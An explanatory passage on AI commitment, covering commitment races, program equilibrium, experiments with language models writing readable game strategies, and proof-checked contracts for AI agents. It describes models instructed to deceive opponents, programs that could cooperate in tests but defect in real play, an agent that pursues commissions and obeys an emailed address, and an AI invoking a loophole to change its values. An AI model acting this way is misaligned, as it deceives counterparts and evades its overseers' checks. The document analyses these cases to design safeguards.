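This works if the agent's knowledge of the digit is stored in one place. A commenter asked what Omega would do if the "coin" were whether 1 is odd or even. Almost everything a program does relies on arithmetic like this, so no single edit would change the answer and leave the rest of the program intact. The commenter concluded that the forecast would depend on the details of Omega's code, and that no way of deciding could do well against every such Omega. The difficulty disappears if Omega tells the agent that the digit is even and the agent can't check, because Omega can then run the agent's code with that message as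 input.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) applies the puzzle to binding. An AI has to write a second program, which will face Omega in its place. The AI can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi, but the second program will be able to. The AI decides only whether the program will pay. Making it pay is like accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, which is an excellent bet for anyone who thinks the two are equally likely. But when the program has to pay, it may have a proof that the digit is even, and from its point of view there was never any chance of winning the $10,000.

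At these stakes the bet is worth taking as long as the chance of an odd digit is above 1 in 101. An author who has done enough arithmetic to be more than about 99 per cent sure that the digit is even should therefore write a program that refuses. But an author who always does the arithmetic first gets nothing from Omega when the digit is odd, if Omega foresees that the same author would have written a program that refuses on finding it even. That is a reason to commit before calculating the digit, or to choose as though one hadn't calculated it. The agent loses something either way, because knowing mathematics is useful for nearly everything else.

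One participant thought the answer might depend on how hard the fact is to prove. If it is as simple as 1 = 1, any designer would have known it from the start and would never have accepted the bet, so it is unclear why the program should pay. That leaves open the cases where the fact is neither obvious nor very hard to prove. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) raises the same difficulty for people who want different things and are building one AI together. They could agree now on how much weight to give each person's aims, but they don't yet know the mathematical facts that determine the right weights. They could also leave the weights for the AI to work out later, or bargain as if they knew even less than they do. Nobody has found an accepted rule for choosing among these options.

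### Racing to commit

Two sides that both try to commit first can both end up worse off, as in the game where a person and an AI each write down a number. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In the table below, Alice's result comes first in each cell.

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
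| Alice drives on | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window and Bob sees her do it, he can only choose between −1 and −10, so he swerves. Bob would like to do the same before she does. If both throw out their wheels before seeing the other do it, they crash.

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that Bob has already committed himself to driving on, and that he will otherwise watch her and respond. Her expected payoff is −0.4 if she commits and about −0.52 if she waits, assuming that two drivers who wait will both swerve. With these payoffs, committing is better whenever the other driver is less than about 5 per cent likely to have committed, so she commits. Bob has the same beliefs about her, so he commits too, and they crash and get −10 each. Both calculated correctly, but they crashed because each underestimated how often drivers like themselves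 commit.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that AI systems that choose only by the consequences of their acts could get into races like this. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to threats it believes. Being first depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that thinks carefully about its rival before committing may discover that the rival has already committed, and then it has to give way. It therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought very much.

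Two AIs might make reasonable commitments and still end up at war. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, each AI rewrites itself to punish bullies severely, but the two use different formulas for a fair split, so they disagree slightly about what bullying is. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution picks the split that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The other AI uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to get.

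The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can differ a good deal. Suppose two AIs are dividing a plot of land. One can use all of it and the other only half, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives each of them half the land. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first two thirds and the second one third, so that each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If each AI is committed to the solution that favours it, their demands add up to seven sixths of the plot, and each regards the other as demanding more than its fair share.

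People rarely get into such trouble, partly because they are bad at committing themselves. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. This would have been far more dangerous if she had been able to bind herself to do it. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless himself, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it. An AI might be able to, because it could alter its own code. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify working on them. One objection is that an AI foolish enough to commit in haste would be too foolish to do much harm. He hopes this is right but wouldn't rely on it.

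### Would wiser agents avoid the race?

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updatelessness about logical facts, argued in 2024 that being updateless probably would not solve these problems, even for very intelligent AIs. If an updateless agent's prior makes it confident that other drivers in a game of Chicken will swerve, its best policy is to drive straight ahead no matter what they do. Two such agents crash because being updateless prevents them from changing course when they see each other coming.

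Soto thinks every agent faces a trade-off. If it lets its action depend on what it learns about a rival, it can avoid a crash, but the rival may exploit this by driving on. If it doesn't, the rival can't exploit it this way, but it may crash. Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't avoid the trade-off, because a rival can exploit that decision too. Which facts are safe to respond to depends on what other agents are like, and agents with different priors will disagree about that. Soto thought it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and bargain with each other without trouble.

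Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents don't need to avoid information. They respond to what they learn as their past selves would have wanted, so knowing more shouldn't hurt them unless someone is determined to punish them for what they know. Soto agreed, and said his argument was about which facts an agent should let affect its actions, not which facts it should learn. This seems right, since a driver who has bound herself to drive on can see the other car and still hit it.

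Yudkowsky has also proposed a way to deal with agents that commit first. Two players have $10 to share, and one announces that it is committed to taking $6. If the other player thinks $5 is fair, it could accept with probability slightly less than 5/6. The first player then expects slightly less than $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more than its fair share, however early it commits. The method also limits the damage from honest disagreement. If the first player believes that $6 is fair, the two still reach a deal about five times in six.

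But this deters only players who would have noticed that being greedy gains them nothing. A player may have committed itself to demanding $6 before finding out how others respond, because it expected most of them to give in. It will keep demanding $6 even if it loses by doing so. Wei Dai, who had been thinking about the problem since 2009, said he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for this one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he didn't have one either and said he was describing properties a solution should have.

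Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will be enough. An AI that gets better at Go will eventually beat any human, but it will never easily beat a copy of itself. As AIs improve, they should find better ways both to cooperate and to get a little more than their share. Their ability to cooperate may improve faster, but a designer can't assume it will when deciding what to build into an AI.

### Commitments that can take in new ideas

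Some commitments are bad because the agent never considered certain possibilities. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) gives an example based on Chicken. Alice faces a driver who can predict her perfectly and who swerves if he foresees that she will drive on no matter what. Her best policy is therefore always to drive on, and she expects to get 0.

Alice doesn't consider that the other driver might be crazy and drive on whatever she does until she sees him drive on. If she keeps to her policy, she crashes into any crazy driver and gets −10. If she swerves, she gets −1. Judged from the start, but with the new possibility included, swerving is better if the chance that the driver is crazy is above one in ten.

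A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new idea and drives on. An open-minded one estimates the probability it should have given to crazy drivers at the outset, had it thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. This differs from ordinary updating. If Alice decides that she should have given crazy drivers a probability of 5 per cent, she still drives on, even though seeing that the other driver hasn't swerved is strong evidence that he is crazy.

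Being open-minded can leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose that Alice, once she thinks of crazy drivers, would put the chance that she is facing one at one half. A sane driver who knows this can deliberately drive on to make her think of them and swerve. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have made him swerve. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy. The alternative would have Alice drive on even when she expects −5 from doing so and −1 from swerving.

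A designer could instead have the AI set aside some probability at the start for things it hasn't thought of. In a reply to a comment under *Open-minded updatelessness*, a co-author agreed that this could make bad commitments less likely. But the agent must still decide what to do when a vague "something else" becomes a specific possibility, such as a crazy driver. Soto regards open-mindedness as a way to choose a sensible point on his trade-off, not a way to avoid it. It may still be the most useful option for a designer who knows that the AI's first beliefs will be incomplete.

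### Bargains that nobody should keep

A commitment can also be harmful when every forecast is right, because of what it binds the agent to do. In one version of the mugging, Omega asks for fifteen murders. One reader thought this could never arise, because anyone who believes that an all-knowing being has asked them to kill people is more likely to have gone insane. Another answered that the same reasoning would apply when Omega asks for $100. A third suggested imagining a world where everyone knows Omega and has seen it keep its promises, so that believing in it is no sign of madness. A participant who tried this felt much less uncomfortable, and inferred that part of the original reluctance came from how other people would see the act.

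The worry about madness is a good one for an AI, because its designer can't be there to check its beliefs. Suppose a stranger tells an AI that a coin has landed tails, and that on heads they would have saved a thousand lives if the AI were willing to kill fifteen people on tails. If the claim is genuine, the policy of killing saves a net 492.5 lives on average. If it is a lie, the AI kills fifteen people for nothing. An AI that only counts lives will adopt the policy once it is about 3 per cent confident that such claims are genuine. Few designers would want to rely on an AI never making an error that small about a stranger's claim.

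The murders also differ from the $100 in who bears the loss. An agent that hands over its own money has accepted a risk for itself, whereas the fifteen people agreed to nothing. Courts in most countries won't enforce a contract to commit a crime, however much the parties stood to gain from it. A designer can likewise bind the AI to keep its bargains except where that would mean killing someone. Omega will foresee the refusal and give the AI nothing on heads in the murder version of the game, but it has no reason to doubt that the AI will pay $100 in the ordinary version. A limit on what the AI may promise does little harm to its credibility on other bargains if outsiders can easily tell which ones the limit rules out.

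### What an escape clause costs

Other exceptions depend on circumstances. In the ordinary mugging, the AI might occasionally need its last $100 to keep a hospital generator running, and an escape clause would let it refuse. Let *K* be the full cost of paying in such a case, including the $100. Suppose first that Omega can foresee exactly when the clause would apply. In those cases, an AI without the clause has an expected gain of (10,000 − *K*)/2. An AI with the clause has an expected gain of zero, since it refuses on tails and Omega withholds the prize on heads. The clause is therefore worth having only if *K* is more than $10,000, so even a loss far greater than the usual $100 may not justify it.

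Things are worse if Omega can't tell which cases are exceptional. Suppose it gives the prize only to agents that would pay at least 99 per cent of the time, and the AI's exceptions come up 2 per cent of the time. An AI with the exception clause then never wins the prize. The designer can either bind the AI without exceptions or not bind it at all, and binding has the higher expected value until *K* reaches about $495,000. If Omega could recognise the exceptions, the designer would let the AI off once *K* reached $10,000.

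Someone also has to decide when the clause applies. After tails, an AI that chooses by the effects of its acts keeps $100 each time it finds an excuse to invoke the clause. If it wrongly does so in one ordinary case out of five, and Omega foresees this, the commitment is worth $3,960 instead of $4,950. A designer can reduce this loss by tying the clause to facts that others can check, such as whether the hospital has lost power, but a clause that precise will miss some emergencies.

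Escape clauses are especially disadvantageous in a commitment race. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If verifying each other's commitments takes time, both may lock in the demand and find out too late that the total is 120 per cent. Each could add a clause that withdraws its demand if the other's is incompatible. But an AI that sees such a clause in its rival's commitment can safely demand 60 per cent and leave the rival with 40, so each has a reason to omit the clause.

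A compulsory cooling-off period might help. Neither commitment would bind until the period ended, and each AI could withdraw after seeing what the other had chosen. That would prevent some accidental clashes, but each AI might then try to be the first to refuse to withdraw.

### Renegotiating without giving way

The Center on Long-Term Risk is more hopeful about commitments that keep an AI's demands the same and change only what happens if bargaining fails. In one example, two AIs are negotiating over what values to give a successor. One demands 50 per cent of the say and the other 80 per cent, so they can't agree, and under their original programs the second would set off a doomsday device. Each could instead submit a renegotiation program, which makes the same demand but proposes an outcome better for both if the demands clash and the other side has also submitted a renegotiation program.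 If the proposals match, they take that outcome. Here, both would still try to seize power, but without the doomsday device. Because neither AI lowers its demand, the change doesn't make either one easier to exploit.

This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Another example is a surrogate goal. An AI that expects threats against people it cares about could come to care just as much about something harmless, such as whether anyone destroys a worthless token. If destroying the token is also easier than hurting those people, a blackmailer has a reason to threaten the token instead. The AI is as likely to give in as before, but if it refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, nobody gets hurt.

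The protection could encourage agents to take more risks. If failure no longer means a doomsday device, an AI might demand 90 per cent instead of 80. Its rival can foresee this, and may accept the arrangement only if it is sure taking part won't raise anyone's demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it an open question how the rival could be sure.

Economists study a related problem in incomplete contracts, which don't specify what should happen in every possible situation. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and writing it all down would cost too much. When something unexpected happens, the parties can renegotiate, or a court can decide what a reasonable agreement would have included. But the prospect of renegotiation can stop people from making a good bargain. Suppose a supplier would have to spend $60 making a part that only one customer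 can use, and the customer agrees to pay $100. Once the part exists, the customer can offer $50 and threaten to walk away, and the supplier would do better to accept than to keep a useless part. A supplier who foresees this won't make the part unless the price is firmly fixed.

Code that binds an AI is incomplete in the same way, but there is no court to fill the gaps. When something happens that the designer didn't foresee, the program does whatever its instructions imply, even if nobody would have wanted it. Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda gives an example of a sensible rule with such a gap. Developers who worry about an AI's goals drifting might forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, a surviving AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal, even to make the next war less destructive. The agenda suggests an exception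 for surrogate goals when the AI can't possibly consult a human. This would fill the gap, but an AI that wanted to change its values for some other reason would then have a reason to conclude that it couldn't reach anyone and that its new goal was a surrogate.

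## How can code make an AI's commitment one that others can rely on?

Omega can tell whether an agent will pay, but most of the people and programs an AI deals with can't. If a designer wants to gain by binding an AI, the AI has to keep its commitment, and the other party has to be able to tell that it will. Suppose Omega couldn't inspect the AI and had to act on an opinion that might be wrong. Before the toss, the AI would then expect to gain these amounts:

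| | Omega thinks it would pay | Omega thinks it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI would pay on tails | +$4,950 | −$50 |
| AI would refuse on tails | +$5,000 | $0 |

Whatever Omega thinks, an AI that would refuse does $50 better. A designer who binds an AI without convincing anyone therefore loses money on average, and a designer who can fake a commitment does best. A sensible trading partner knows this and won't take an AI's word.

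A line in a conventional program can ensure that an AI pays, and anyone who reads the program can see that it will. But developers don't make language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, "simply by writing code". A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and none of them is a rule for what to do after tails. Its developer can publish a rule that the model should keep its promises, train the model to follow the rule and repeat it in the model's instructions. Yet *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that text can't make an agent comply, and training only makes compliance more likely. An agent may make a mistake or obey an instruction hidden in an email. It may also meet a persuasive argument for breaking its word, and after tails there is a good argument for keeping the $100.

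Outsiders can't tell whether an AI will keep a commitment by inspecting the model. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that feeding one neural network's parameters into another would take far too much computation. The parameters would also be hard to interpret, since quite different sets of them can produce the same behaviour.

Code can let others rely on an AI's commitment in two ways. The model can write a short program to act on its behalf, which others can read. Or someone can put a check between the model and the actions it might take, so that nobody has to trust the model.

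### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. In his version of a game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an act directly. The programs receive each other's text and then choose the acts. A pair of programs is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma shows what this makes possible. The payoffs below, with Alice's first, come from the experiments in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025).

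| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Alice and Bob choose their acts directly, both defect and get 1 each. Alice could instead submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If Bob submits the same program, both cooperate and get 3 each. If he submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, so this is an equilibrium.

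Even an agent that follows causal decision theory, which would defect against its twin, would be willing to submit this program. Bob's program reads the text of Alice's program before acting, so her choice of program causally affects his move.

The programs cooperate only if their text matches exactly. If Bob's programmer renames a variable or adds a comment, both programs defect, even though the change makes no other difference to how they behave. Having Alice's program check whether Bob's behaves like hers, whatever its text, would not always work, because a result in computer science called Rice's theorem rules out a program that can answer such questions correctly about every other program.

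One remedy is to look for a proof. A program called FairBot, which Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described in 2014, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that they aren't. It states that if we can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", we can prove X. The argument runs as follows:

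1. Suppose there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Each would find the proof and cooperate.
3. We can therefore prove from their code that if their cooperation is provable, they cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, their cooperation is provable.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The two programs don't need to have any text in common. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation, so it defects and gets a payoff of 1. It doesn't need to answer every question about other programs, because it defects whenever it fails to find a proof. However, a real FairBot has to stop searching eventually, and may then defect against a program that would have cooperated.

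It is often easier to run a program than to prove something about it. FairBot could instead run the other program and copy what it does, but two programs like this would go on running each other forever. We can fix this with a little randomness. Let the program cooperate outright 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise run the other program against its own text and copy the result. When two of them meet, the chain of runs ends after about 100 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies this, and so on back to the start. A program that plays against this one expects the following:

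| How often it cooperates | Its expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.04 |
| Half the time | 2.27 |
| Always | 3 |

This works only if the trial run is a fair test. A program that could tell a trial run from the real game could cooperate in the trial and then defect.

Readable programs also don't determine which bargain the players strike. Lin and colleagues note that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone. Alice's program might defect 30 per cent of the time and require Bob's to always cooperate. She would then expect 3.6 and he would expect 2.1, which is still more than the 1 he gets if they both defect. But Bob's program may make the opposite demand, which would put them back in a commitment race.

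### Can a language model read the other program?

Until recently, people studied these games mostly on paper, with programs written by hand. In one of the few earlier experiments, AI agents that learned by trial and error and could see each other's strategies failed to settle on cooperation. Language models can read and write code, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether the models could play these games.

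The researchers first asked models to predict, from code alone, whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The strategies came from a public library. The researchers removed the comments, which might give the answer away, and in the hardest version they also replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when only the strategies' names were hidden and 84 per cent when all names were scrambled. The small model Mistral Small was right only 40 per cent of the time at first, worse than a coin toss, but reached 80 per cent when told to reason step by step. Models had more trouble with strategies that involve chance.

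An accuracy of 88 per cent would be high enough to make cooperating the better choice with a reader that cooperates only with programs it judges to be cooperative. Suppose the reader judges correctly with probability *q*. In a one-shot game with the payoffs above, a program that cooperates has an expected payoff of 3*q*, and one that defects has an expected payoff of 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At 88 per cent, the expected payoff is 2.64 for cooperating and 1.48 for defecting.

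This calculation overstates the models' ability, because those strategies weren't written to fool them. A program that cooperates for ten rounds and defects in the eleventh would count as cooperative in the test, and someone who knew how the reader worked could write many such programs. However, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

In the second set of experiments, copies of the model Kimi K2 played against each other. Each copy described a strategy in words, then wrote it as a Python program. The two programs played ten rounds of a game and could read each other's code. Before writing its next program, each copy could study the other's last one and see the results of earlier rounds. This process was repeated ten times per match, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran ten matches for each pairing.

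The experiments used the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player gets 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points if the other player takes one. The copies had one of three aims: to score as much as possible, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to do so using deception where it helped.

The copies' code reflected the aims they were given. Copies told to avoid deception mostly wrote defences against exploitation and were the main ones to imitate their opponents' moves. Those told to deceive made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not score substantially more than their opponents in either game.

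That is encouraging for anyone who hopes readable code will make breach unprofitable. But all the players were copies of one model, so a deceiver never met an opponent much worse than itself at reading code. The commitments were also short, because each program was binding for only ten rounds before the copy could write a new one.

Lin and colleagues independently worked on a similar idea. In their method, a language model repeatedly rewrites its program in response to the other player's code, using game scores and tests of whether the program runs. They report success in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging game. These are less demanding tests of commitment, since players who want the same outcome have little to gain from breaking an agreement.

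Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that developers can't get the same benefits by training models to be generous. An agent with access to someone's bank account shouldn't give their money away, and one negotiating a contract shouldn't split the difference if a better deal is available. A readable program can protect its owner from exploitation and still cooperate with others that do the same.

### Showing which program is running

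Even after reading Bob's program, Alice needs to know that he will run it. Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall* that program equilibrium runs into difficulty when players can't inspect all of the code or when someone can change it afterward.

Some processors now offer a partial solution called a trusted execution environment, a sealed area in which a program can run without the computer's owner being able to read its data or alter its code. In remote attestation, the hardware supplies cryptographic evidence of which code is running there, so an outsider can check that it matches the code they inspected. Schlegel and Sun cite work that found a slowdown of less than 7 per cent on recent Nvidia chips. They also mention attacks in which researchers recovered secrets from sealed areas by studying the timing of operations or patterns of memory use.

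Attestation can confirm that Bob is using the same language model as last week, but Alice still won't know what the model will do, because she can't work that out from its weights. Attestation is much more useful when Bob uses a short program that she can understand.

Schlegel and Sun consider a promise that people can't reliably make, which is to forget something. Suppose Alice wants to sell Bob a secret. He won't pay until he has checked that it is worth having, but once he has seen it, he has no need to pay. This problem, described by the economist Kenneth Arrow, often prevents a sale that both sides want. Bob can instead send an AI agent that runs in a sealed area, examines the secret, decides whether to buy it, and deletes what it learned if it decides not to. Alice can check beforehand that the program will do this and keep no hidden copy.

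Bob, much like Parfit's hitchhiker, needs someone to believe that he will keep his promise. Inspecting the program gives that person a reason to believe him, as a trustworthy face would have given the hitchhiker's driver.

### A proof before every step

Most tasks people want AI agents to do, such as booking hotels or answering email, are too varied for a short program to handle. The agent therefore has to use a language model, which nobody can fully inspect.

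People who don't trust each other usually rely on legal contracts. Someone who breaks a contract may have to pay compensation, and so has a reason to keep it. An AI agent generally can't be held legally liable for a breach, although the company behind it may be. Even if the agent were liable, a penalty might not deter it. Compensation also doesn't help much if the agent has sent a copy of someone's passport to a thief.

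Ciliberto and colleagues propose to prevent the breach instead. The two parties write their contract in a precise formal language. Before taking any action the contract covers, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the terms. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Three clauses must hold at all times:

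- The agent commits no more than €2,000, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The family also puts €300 in escrow as the agency's fee. The Airlock releases the money to the agency when the agent proves that it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses, or 30 days pass first, the family gets the €300 back.

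Because no formula can determine whether a hotel is nice, the parties agree at the start on a specific AI model and prompt for rating hotels from photographs and reviews, and they accept the resulting rating as final.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with an agent that doesn't have the family's interests at heart:

| What the agent tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Refused, because the hotel has no rating |
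| Ask for a rating of the Belvedere | The rating is 5 |
| Ask again, hoping for better | The rating is still 5 |
| Ask for a rating of the Hotel Aurora | The rating is 8 |
| Book the Aurora for the first night at €900 | Booked |
| Send the passport to an address given in an email | Refused, because the address isn't the consulate's |
| Claim the €300 | Refused, because the visa is still pending |
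| Claim the €300 after the consulate has granted the visa and the bookings are complete | Paid |

In each refused case, the agent had to prove a false claim, so it couldn't produce a proof. The Airlock therefore doesn't need to detect that the agent wanted a commission or that the email was a trick.

Suppose the agent has committed €900 and wants to book the second night for €1,200. The total would be €2,100, so no proof exists. At €600 the total would be €1,500, and the proof is simple arithmetic. The contract sets no limit for any one night, so the agent can divide the money as it likes. In general, the proof must cover every situation consistent with what the agent can see, and every result the booking might have. Prices and other facts may change while the agent prepares its proof, so the proof must also allow for a stated delay.

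The agent must also show that its request has at least one possible result under the agreed description of the tool. Otherwise it could request something the description doesn't cover, and then every possible result would respect the clauses only because there were no possible results.

Other safety systems use a fixed set of rules to decide which actions an agent may take. Whoever writes the rules has to foresee every way a permitted action could do harm, and the rules must be simple enough for a program to apply on the spot. With the Airlock, the agent has to find the argument for each action, which may take a lot of work. The Airlock only has to check that argument, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

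### What is proved and what is assumed

The main theorem in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* is that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. It applies to an agent that is trying to cheat as much as to an honest one. Ciliberto and colleagues have also written a version of the framework in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

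1. The proof checker accepts only correct proofs.
2. The description of each tool covers everything that can happen while the tool is running.
3. The contract starts only when all its clauses hold, and whatever the Airlock does by itself between the agent's requests keeps them true.
4. The Airlock's software runs as specified.

None of these assumptions is about the agent, which is the main attraction of the approach. Neither the family nor anyone predicting the agent's behaviour has to judge its character. If the assumptions are right, both parties know that the clauses will hold because the agent has no way to break them.

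The second assumption seems most likely to fail in ordinary use. In the travel contract, the amount of a booking is supposed to cap what the hotel can charge. If a hotel adds €50 for towels, the family may end up spending more than €2,000, even though every proof was correct. Someone has to check what the hotel's booking system does, and check again whenever the hotel changes it. Ciliberto and colleagues hope that people will package tools for common tasks, such as payments, with their descriptions and guarantees, so that each new contract doesn't have to start from nothing.

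The clauses may also fail to capture what the parties wanted. The contract requires a recorded rating of at least 7, but a bad hotel with flattering photographs might get that rating. A precise contract is as likely as any other to omit something, and the Airlock will enforce it despite the omission.

The theorem doesn't show that the agent will do its job. An agent that does nothing for 30 days breaks none of the clauses, and the family gets its €300 back but has no holiday. The escrow gives the agency a reason to do the work. It also protects the agency, because the family can't withhold the fee once the agent proves it has finished.

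Such an arrangement could also make an AI pay Omega. The AI's designer would place $100 in escrow before the toss, for release to Omega on tails. The AI couldn't then keep the money, whereas under Nesov's contract it could still refuse to pay and accept the penalty. If Omega also put its $10,000 in escrow, for release to the AI on heads, the mugging would become an ordinary bet on a coin, and nobody would need to predict anything. Like Nesov's contract, though, the escrow helps only if somebody sets it up before the toss.

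### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold digital money and pay it out automatically when certain conditions are met. Anyone can usually read the program, and if its developers left no way to change it, nobody can stop the payment. A smart contract can therefore make a commitment about money on the ledger binding and let others check it.

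Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a smart contract binds only what happens on a blockchain, while theirs binds actions such as bookings and sending documents. A smart contract could hold the family's €300, but it couldn't stop the agent from emailing the passport to a stranger. The Airlock can prevent that because it holds the passport and the agent has no other way to send it.

Smart contracts and the Airlock differ less in how they get information about the world. A smart contract can't check whether the consulate has granted the visa, so someone has to report it. The Airlock also relies on reports, which are messages from the consulate and the hotels' booking systems. Both are only as reliable as the information they receive. The two approaches can also be combined, since the Airlock could use a blockchain to make its payments.

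A smart contract would work well for the mugging if Omega accepted digital money and everyone could agree on how the coin had landed. The designer would deposit $100 in the contract before the toss, and the contract would pay Omega if the agent lost.

### Commitments that people can plan around

In all these cases an AI binds itself because somebody might otherwise expect it to break the bargain. An AI can also have a reason to commit itself when nobody distrusts it, because people can plan better if they know what it will do.

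Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, study a robot whose only aim is to increase the power of the people around it. By power they mean, roughly, the number of different goals a person could achieve if they wanted to. The robot doesn't try to guess which of these goals the person really has. For one person at one moment, the measure is

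power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of achieving the goal)^ζ.

The number ζ is greater than 1, so that two goals a person can be sure of achieving count for more than four that each depend on a coin toss. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

In their simplest example, the robot can do task A or task B, and a person wants one of them done. The person can press one of two buttons. The robot can do a task without waiting, or it can leave the buttons unlabelled and respond to whichever one the person presses. It can also label them, which commits it to doing A if the person presses one button and B if they press the other.

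| What the robot does | Chance of success if the person wants A | Chance of success if the person wants B | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does A without waiting | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Leaves the buttons unlabelled | ½ | ½ | −1 bit |
| Labels the buttons | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |

The robot might have the same plan for both buttons whether or not it labels them, but labels let the person get whichever task they want. Without them, the person has to guess what each button does, so the buttons are worse than useless.

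This assumes the person never presses the wrong button. If they press the right one 90 per cent of the time, the sum is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, and their power is about 0.7 bits. Labelling is better than doing A as long as they press the right button more than about 71 per cent of the time. A robot that thought people were more careless than this would choose a task for them.

Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result, revised in their *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). It covers a robot that can bind itself at the start to any fixed plan, and one perfectly rational person who thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out. It assumes that the person's goals don't depend on whether the robot commits. If the robot commits to the plan it would have followed anyway, it then does at least as well as if it followed that plan without committing, and usually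 better.

The proof compares two situations in which the robot behaves the same way, but the person knows what it will do in only one of them. Someone who knows the plan can always act as they would have without knowing it, so they are at least as likely to achieve any given goal. Usually they can do better. Since the robot wants people to be able to achieve more goals, it prefers to commit.

The 2026 version also claims that no other commitment would be better than this one, which seems too strong. With unlabelled buttons, the robot's best plan is to ignore them and do A, because 0 bits is better than −1. Committing to that plan would still leave the person with 0 bits of power, whereas labelling the buttons would give them 1. The proof does show that announcing a plan is at least as good as keeping it secret. To choose the best plan to announce, the robot has to consider what people could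 do with each one.

The result also depends on how the person forms their beliefs. In the 2025 model, the person expects the robot to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic. Real people learn what a machine does by using it, so someone who had pressed the unlabelled buttons a few times would know what each one did. The labels would then add little, unless the robot might change its plan.

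Unlike the AI in the mugging, which commits itself to an act it will later have reason to avoid, the robot can gain by committing itself to something it was going to do anyway, because all the benefit comes from people knowing that it will do it. Its designer doesn't need to worry that the robot will later have reason to break its promise, but still needs one of the devices above to make people believe it.

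In another example, the robot commits to obeying an order only after the person has confirmed it a set number of times. Suppose the person makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the result to them by 1 per cent. Allowing for delay, the person's chance of getting what they want is worth 0.891 if the robot obeys at once and 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation. With two confirmations it falls to 0.958, because the person has more chances to make a mistake and must start again after each one. The robot therefore asks once. Because the number is fixed in advance, the person knows that the robot is checking the order, not refusing it.

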